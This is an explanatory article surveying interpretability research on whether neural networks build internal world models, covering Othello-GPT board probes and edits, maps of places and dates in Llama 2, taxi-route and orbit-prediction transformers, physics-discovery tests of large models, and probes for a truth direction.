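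The opening move C5 shows what the task involves. Rows run from A at the top to H at the bottom, and columns from 1 to 8. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. When black plays C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between black discs on C5 and E5 and turns black, which leaves white with only the disc on E4.

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | × | ● | × |
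| **D** | | ● | ● | |
| **E** | | ○ | ● | × |

White's legal replies, marked ×, are C4, C6 and E6, because each traps one black disc against E4. A network could simply memorize that the token "C5" can be followed by "C4", "C6" or "E6". Twenty moves into a game, there are far too many possible move sequences to memorize, and tracking the board would be a much more compact solution.

### Reading the board, then editing it

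Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had errors above 20 percent at every layer. A slightly more complex probe, a two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe had an error of 26.2 percent on a network with random weights. Even a random network preserves some information about the moves, so a powerful probe might work out the board by itself. This probe evidently couldn't do much of that work, which means that Othello-GPT had learned to do most of the computation during training.

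They then edited the internal board. Suppose a researcher changes the activations for the position above until the probe's output for D5 is white again. If the network computes its predictions from a board, they should no longer include C6, since a disc there would no longer trap anything. They should now include B5, D3 and F5, which trap C5, D4 and E5 against the white disc on D5, and should still include C4 and E6. No real game reaches this position after one move, because black's first move always flips a disc.

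Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such edits to positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 to positions that it can't. They repeated each edit at successive layers because later layers partly undid it. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Predictions made without the edit would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors.

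The unreachable boards are the most informative part of the experiment. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned from its training data which moves usually follow them. Yet the moves it predicted were still legal on those boards.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent at the best layer.

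In the worked position it is white's turn, so E4 is "mine" and the four black discs are "yours". If white plays C4, D4 turns white and the turn passes to black. E5 is still black but is now "mine". A probe for "black" would have to read the same direction in opposite ways on odd and even turns, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. The labels that seem natural to a person were wrong for this network, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing.

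The better labels also made editing simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. These results make it less likely that the earlier edits worked only because of a quirk of a complicated probe.

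*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the research on this network as showing that it first updates its representation of the board, then uses that to predict legal moves. This account is too simple for the late game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may work once most squares are full, because a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

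The network is also least reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1 percent at move 58. Linear probes could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn, so the activations carry information about the rules as well as the position.

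### Seven more models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. Learning the rules took a lot of data. After training on 20,000 games, GPT-2 still chose illegal moves 26.8 percent of the time.

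Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99 percent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. Their detailed measurements are less direct. They searched for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without specifying which activations corresponded. After the mapping, the models' similarity ranged from about 73 to 97 percent.

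The comparison measures agreement between models, and two models that learned from the same lists could agree for reasons other than representing the board. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves more than a quarter of the time. High similarity among networks that hadn't mastered the rules is weak evidence that they had an accurate board. The study shows that many kinds of model can learn legal play, but the editing experiments remain better evidence for an internal board.

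### One move list, two boards

In ordinary Othello, a list of moves determines the position. Chawla and colleagues invented variants with different rules, so the position also depends on which game is being played. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change color. If black traps white discs on D3, D4 and D5, the standard rules turn all three black, but NoMidFlip leaves D4 white. The same list of moves can be legal in both games and lead to different boards.

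A network trained on an equal mixture of the two games sees only the moves. While a list s fits both games, the best prediction for a next move x is a weighted average:

P(x | s) = P(g₁ | s) · [x is legal in g₁] / n₁ + P(g₂ | s) · [x is legal in g₂] / n₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the games, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of legal moves in each, and a bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose both games are equally likely, with four legal moves under the standard rules and five under NoMidFlip. A move legal in both games should get a probability of 1/8 + 1/10, or 22.5 percent, and a move legal only under the standard rules should get 12.5 percent.

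Chawla and colleagues found that the mixed network came close to these ideal predictions by keeping information about both boards. It used nearly the same directions for both games, which differed most for the squares where the games were most likely to disagree. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of its eight layers determined which game's rules had more influence. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48 percent normally went to moves legal in the standard game. Steering those components raised that share to 68 percent or cut it to 1 percent.

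The result was different for DelFlank, a variant that starts from a different position, has much looser rules about where a disc may go, and deletes trapped discs. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in standard Othello for long. Of 20 million, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to be legal in both games at move 5 and only about 19 at move 10. A longer list of moves that fits both games therefore almost certainly came from standard Othello, and the network settled on that board early. On such lists, a probe for the standard board was about 99 percent accurate, while a probe for the DelFlank board was about 67 percent accurate.

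So when two worlds fit the same text, the network weights each world by how often that world produced such text in training, and it may almost stop representing one of them. That is sensible prediction, but it can be wrong about a particular case. If two people were playing DelFlank and happened to make twenty moves that were also legal in Othello, the network would mostly represent the Othello board rather than the one in front of them.

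### Maps of places and dates in Llama 2

Researchers can't compute the true state behind natural language from a set of rules, but they do know where cities are and when people died. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released that year. They fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations, then tested the probes on names left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

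| What the probe predicts | Smallest model (7 billion weights) | Largest model (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the world map could be misleading, because a model might record only which country each place is in and the probe might learn where the countries are. When they fitted the probe without any places from a given country, it tended to put that country's places in roughly the right direction but not at the right location. They called this weak evidence that the model had learned some geography itself.

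*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that a predictor given only each place's correct country scores about 0.96 on the same worldwide places, higher than any Llama 2 model. A model could therefore score high without encoding that Paris is north of Lyon. Within countries, the smallest Llama 2 model's predicted latitudes correlated only weakly with the true ones, at 0.35. Half of its predictions missed by more than about 760 kilometers, nearly twice the distance between Paris and Lyon.

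Barenholtz also ran the test on static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record which other words a word tends to appear near. No network processes the name. These vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on coordinates. Vectors for eastern places, for instance, were closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those for western places were closer to the names of American universities. The score rose to 0.79 when Barenholtz used a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so that places with the same name no longer shared a vector. The smallest Llama 2 model scored about 0.9 on the same places. The article vectors did about as well as Llama 2 on dates of death. Llama 2's clearest remaining advantage was its precision about places.

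*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why word associations should contain maps. It measures the association between words i and j by approximately log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two appear near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each appears. The association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January goes with February about as often as November goes with December. Any table of associations with that symmetry breaks down into waves, and the two longest waves place month m at the point (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), up to a scaling factor. The twelve points form a circle, which is the shape researchers find in language models' activations. Years and places give open curves and sheets, from which a linear probe can recover dates and coordinates.

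The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The time of year also affects the use of many other words, so the pattern appears in those words too. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to chords in Bach's chorales and to objects in the night sky. The night-sky objects lie on a sphere in the word statistics of a short field guide and, more clearly, in the activations of a large language model.

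This work counts against treating a decoded map as proof that a model has learned more than word associations. The map still reflects the real sky, because field guides mention certain stars together because they are close together in the sky. A model that learns these associations also learns the sky's structure, although it would inherit any mistake the guides share.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

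Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that decoding their maps from Llama 2 did not show that the model used them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask that a representation play a causal role in the relevant behavior and that the system exploit it to succeed at a task, which is the condition Williams discusses.

Steering can show that a feature affects a model's output without showing that the model uses the feature to get answers right. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in which researchers greatly amplified a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly affected the output, but a false answer can't show how the feature contributes to true ones. By contrast, after the Othello edits, the network produced the correct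 legal moves for the edited board almost without error, on boards that the researchers had chosen in advance. This answers the objection about use for Othello-GPT, although late in the game the model doesn't use only the board.

The evidence for Llama 2 is more limited. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the value of a single neuron and shifted the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) mapped the curve along which the smallest Llama 2 model arranges release dates, then shifted the model's activations towards chosen points on it. Across 1,400 works, this made the model more likely to give a year close to the target, but only when the shift was made in roughly the first half of its layers. The timeline therefore affects answers about dates, though much less reliably than the Othello board affects moves. Modell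 did not try the same with places.

Even a perfect edit to the network's internal board would not settle what its squares refer to. Reflecting an Othello board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps C5 with E3 but leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so a legal list of moves is still legal when reflected. The structure of the network's board therefore doesn't determine whether a given square stands for C5 or E3. People's use of the labels determines that, if anything does.

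### Sixty-four squares and a city

A skeptic can accept every Othello result and still doubt that ordinary text gives a model anything similar to learn. An Othello board has 64 squares, each in one of three states, which allows at most about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements, and under the standard rules a complete move list determines exactly one of them. The random training games also contained no lies, fiction or mistakes. Ordinary text can contain all three, and no amount of it completely determines the state of a city like Paris.

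The variants of Othello partly answer this objection, since they show a network handling text that fits more than one situation. But there were still only two possible games, and Chawla and colleagues warn that real text involves many sets of rules, mostly unstated. Training on human games already makes a difference. Probes on the Othello-GPT trained on championship games never got below 9.4 percent error, and Cao and colleagues cite later work in which such a network treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it.

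The Llama 2 maps bear more directly on the objection because they come from ordinary text. They also suggest that the model's map matches the world less closely where the text gives less detail. For the largest model, the score fell from 0.911 for places around the world to 0.359 for places within New York City, many of them schools, churches and bridges that few people write about.

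## Do these internal models hold up when the task changes?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that had learned to continue taxi rides through Manhattan had also learned the layout of the streets. A good street map lets someone plan a route, get around a closed road, or work out that two sets of directions end at the same corner. A network that has learned only a collection of shortcuts may do well on the task it was trained on and fail on a different one.

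A test of whether a network's next move is legal can be far too easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it stores nothing about the board.

### Two routes to the same corner

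An imaginary town has four avenues, numbered from west to east, and four streets, numbered from south to north. A taxi starts at First Avenue and First Street and moves one block at a time.

| Route so far | Corner reached | Legal next moves | Can it now go east twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, north | Second Avenue and Second Street | All four | Yes |
| North, east | Second Avenue and Second Street | All four | Yes |
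| East, east, north | Third Avenue and Second Street | All four | No |

A model that has learned this town must allow the same continuations after "east, north" as after "north, east", because both routes end at the same corner. It must also distinguish that corner from the one at Third Avenue. A test of single moves can't detect a failure to tell the two corners apart, because all four moves are legal at both and the difference shows only when the taxi tries to go east twice.

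The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalizes this idea to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let L(q) be the set of all legal continuations from state q. If the system has no redundant states, then L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂) for any two different states q₁ and q₂, so some continuation is legal from one but not the other. Let M(s) be the set of continuations a model accepts after a history s, where accepting a continuation means giving every move in it a probability above some threshold (1 percent in the taxi experiment). The model has recovered the system if M(s) = L(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to it.

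Vafa and colleagues derive two scores from this. For compression, they take two histories that lead to the same state and look for a continuation that the model accepts after one and rejects after the other. The pair scores 1 if there is none and 0 otherwise. For distinction, they take histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states. If B is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, the model's recall is

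|B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|

which is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. A model that confused Second Avenue with Third would miss "east, east" and lose recall, however many legal turns it made.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, using a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. The networks had up to 1.5 billion weights and were not given a map.

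The networks did extremely well on the usual measures. Their top choice was a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips. A linear probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations. The networks scored much lower on the new measures.

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
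|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

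The problem had practical effects when the networks had to reroute after detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of the shortest-path network's moves with random legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk network still completed 74 percent of its routes when three quarters of its moves were random. The pattern was the same in Othello. A network trained on random games scored well on both measures and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed. Training data made up of skilled games or shortest paths leaves out most of the situations that a detour creates.

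### A good map and a lost taxi

A bad route could come from a bad map, or from a good map and a mistake about where the taxi is. We can't tell which from the output alone, so *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and found a nearly complete map.

For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average. Using the resulting directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They then subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual position and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the network responded in more than half of the trials by choosing the move that would reach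 the destination from the substituted intersection. Given a position and a move, a probe identified the correct next intersection 89 percent of the time, so the activations also carried information about how the streets connect.

The network was weak at keeping track of its position. It has to fit more than 4,500 directions for intersections into a space where 244 dimensions account for 90 percent of the variation, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the network makes a move that would have been legal there. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such cases made up 0.1 percent of training but 5.4 percent of the test that produced the impossible map. The original control spread its errors at random, which may be why it gave a much better map.

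The compression score partly measures the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the activations represented the correct intersection for both routes, and the errors arose during the continuations. Strengthening the signal for the true position after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

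This defense doesn't extend to the two networks trained on shortest paths, where the same method identified only 13 and 17 percent of intersections at least nine times in ten. (These figures aren't directly comparable to the probe's 91 percent, which is a share of all examples.) Both networks did contain a working compass, a set of directions in their activations that pointed towards the destination and affected their moves. They could head the right way without representing most of the streets, which fits their good routes and their failure after a few detours.

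Better training helps these internal models hold up when the task changes. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and 85 percent of its routes still succeeded when random detours were forced on three quarters of the moves. When they also trained the network to predict its own next activations, which rewards it for carrying forward a compact summary of its situation, the success rate rose to 95 percent and the compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several moves at once improved both scores on shortest paths, but on random walks Teoh and colleagues found that it improved only the detour score.

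### Learning a new task from a few examples

A detour changes the situation but not the network's task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task itself. They reasoned that how a model generalizes from a little new data shows what it has learned, and they called their test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. Unlike the probes in earlier experiments, this one doesn't read the model's activations.

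To run this test in the four-by-four town, a researcher would label every corner 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. She would fine-tune the model on some routes and the labels of the corners where they end, then ask it to label other routes. She would repeat this with many sets of coin tosses. A model that generalizes by corner should always give "east, north" and "north, east" the same label, but it should give "east, north" and "east, east, north" the same label only about half the time.

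Let φ(x) be the state that an input x leads to, and m_D(x) the model's answer after fine-tuning on a dataset D. The tendency to respect state is

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

and the tendency to distinguish state is

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every route the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing one state from another.

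A transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) trained on Othello chose legal moves 99.9 percent of the time but scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions. But the taxi network also had an accurate map, and the grouping made many errors about position harmless.

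The Othello network's earlier training evidently taught it something useful about the board, despite its low scores when it had to generalize board by board from a hundred arbitrary labels. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict whether black or white had more discs after each move. It was right 95.6 percent of the time, against 75.4 percent for the untrained network.

### Orbits without gravity

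The best-known use of the inductive bias probe concerns planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's force.

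"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. But when it was fine-tuned on small datasets whose answers depended on the planets' state (their masses, relative positions and velocities), it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

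They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that summarized its predictions. Five samples of data produced five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

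As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it. The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the transformer lacks Newton's law. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and if those predictions follow no simple law, the search could easily return a different formula each time.

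### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometers wide, and treated each bin as a separate token. Before training, the network's vectors for neighboring bins were no more alike than its vectors for distant ones, so it had to learn from examples which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe fitted to the trained vectors matched the true positions with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit passed through those vectors became four blurred clusters of points. Without accurate positions, the network can't work out a planet's distance from the sun or the force that depends on it.

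Liu and colleagues gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This preserved the closeness of nearby positions, but it also let small errors grow as the network built on its own predictions, so that the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

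When the new network had 100 past positions to work from, it learned something close to Kepler's account. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of each ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the two latest positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the forces and fell to about 0.9 for the features of the ellipse.

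Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

where r is now the planet's position measured from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose that GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' data, and that a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls the first coordinate back by 0.04, to 0.980, which is where the circle goes. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something like this pull, whereas one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it round.

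Kepler's ellipses are also a true description of orbits, so the network with the longer history learned real structure. It also made more accurate long-range predictions, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favor Kepler's ellipses, and the other network learned Newton's forces only because the researchers had limited how much of the past it received as input.

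The reply answers only part of the original challenge. Liu and colleagues used the same sun in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to infer a mass. They also looked for forces with linear probes instead of fine-tuning the network on new problems. Their result shows that the format of the data and the length of the history affect which physical quantities a transformer computes, but not that their network would have passed the test that the original network failed.

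### Large models in altered worlds

The taxi and orbit networks were each trained from random weights on one kind of data. A large language model's training data includes many statements of Newton's law and many worked examples, so the orbit network's failure to rediscover the law is weak evidence about whether a large language model can use it.

Early tests on general models still found similar weaknesses. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a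 planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. That test covered only five solar systems, and the models may not have identified the numbers as forces.

More recent tests change the laws of physics so that a model can't succeed by remembering the right formula. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles or forces that periodically reverse. A model places particles, observes how they move, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts new motions, both of which must be good for it to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 36 percent within five attempts, compared with 4.5 percent for its predecessor,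 GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction errors of the 11 models. These errors kept shrinking as it ran more experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think the model settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. The orbit network also made accurate predictions without a correct law, but GPT-5.5's problem is much milder, since its explanations scored almost as well overall as those of Claude Opus 4.7 (0.59 against 0.61).

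In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls, boxes and one altered physical law, and told them only to explore. A run counted as a discovery if the model stated the correct law and recorded experiments that justified every claim. GPT-6-Astra did this in 16.7 percent of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the correct law in 16.7 percent of runs, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 percent, so part of the difficulty was noticing that something needed explaining.

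One of GPT-6-Astra's successes used the same logic as the Myhill–Nerode test. A red ball and a blue ball had changed color when they first collided and changed back when they collided again. The balls could have been swapping colors, or each could have been flipping between red and blue. The model then collided two red balls, which would stay red if balls swapped colors and turn blue if they flipped, and both stayed red.

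These tests score what a model writes after experimenting, not its activations, so a failure could come from any stage of the work. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that models often propose better laws than the ones they finally choose. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues sorted the failures of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on two sets of problems, one of which included altered laws of gravity. In about a quarter of these failures, the model had recognized evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues then gave this model and two others a running record of each hypothesis and the results for and against it. All three found the correct laws more often, which suggests that some of the failures came from poor use of the evidence rather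 than an inability to represent the law.

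## Does a language model mark statements as true or false inside?

A model could have an accurate map of France in its activations without representing whether any particular sentence about France is true. Since 2022, researchers have looked for a "truth direction" in models' activations that separates true statements from false ones on any topic. Such a direction could help people detect when a chatbot's output contradicts what the model has stored. It also bears on the dispute over "Paris is in France", because the direction might track where Paris is or only what people write about it.

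*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a very small model can learn a truth direction from text where true statements tend to appear near other true ones.

### From sentences to a direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit linear probes in a way that is typical of this research. They save the activation h at the final period of each statement. Each token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence. They subtract the average activation μ, which leaves h̃ = h − μ, and choose the weights w so that

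p = σ(w · h̃), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe's output p works as an estimated probability that the statement is true, and w is the truth direction at that layer.

Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers. The first is 1 if the whole statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 3 if the city is in the country and −3 if it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A researcher fits a probe to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". Both numbers separate these statements, but the second separates them by more, so the probe gives it more weight, with w = (0.2, 0.6). For "Paris is in France", the probe computes 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

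| Statement | True? | Activation | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 3) | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Italy | No | (−1, −3) | 0.12 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 3) | 0.83 |
| Paris is not in Italy | Yes | (1, −3) | 0.17 |

The probe correctly classifies the two statements it learned from but misclassifies the two with "not". If the researcher had fitted it to all four, it would have given the second number no weight, because that number is high for one true statement and one false one. It would then have classified all four correctly.

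Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and a guessing probe scores 0.5. The probe in the example scores 1 on the first two statements and 0 on the last two, where it gives the true statement 0.17 and the false one 0.83. A score of 0 means that the probe separates the statements perfectly but labels them the wrong way round.

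### A search without labels

The early work tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. Because training on people's text and ratings can pass on their mistakes, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction using only the logic of yes and no. They answered each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saved the activations for both versions. They then searched for a probe that made this quantity as small as possible:

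[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "yes" and "no" versions. The quantity is small when the two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Without the last term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would minimize the quantity.

Across five models and ten datasets, this method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own outputs. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on its activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations still contained information about the right answers when the model's output was wrong.

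The method resembles the coherence theory of truth, since it relies on how statements fit together and doesn't check them against the world. It has a similar weakness, because many things besides truth reverse when "yes" becomes "no", including the answer that a person mentioned in the prompt would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the words "yes" and "no", and that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Coherence also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both labelings on the test questions and reported the more accurate one.

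### Probes that ignored "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used statements labelled true or false about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probe was a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. To check that it had learned more than facts about one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It did fairly well.

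Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in simple statements.

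In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first worked out where in the network to look for a truth direction. They gave Llama 2 a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from that run into the first, one position and layer at a time. Copying activations from the end of the sentence moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they searched for the direction there.

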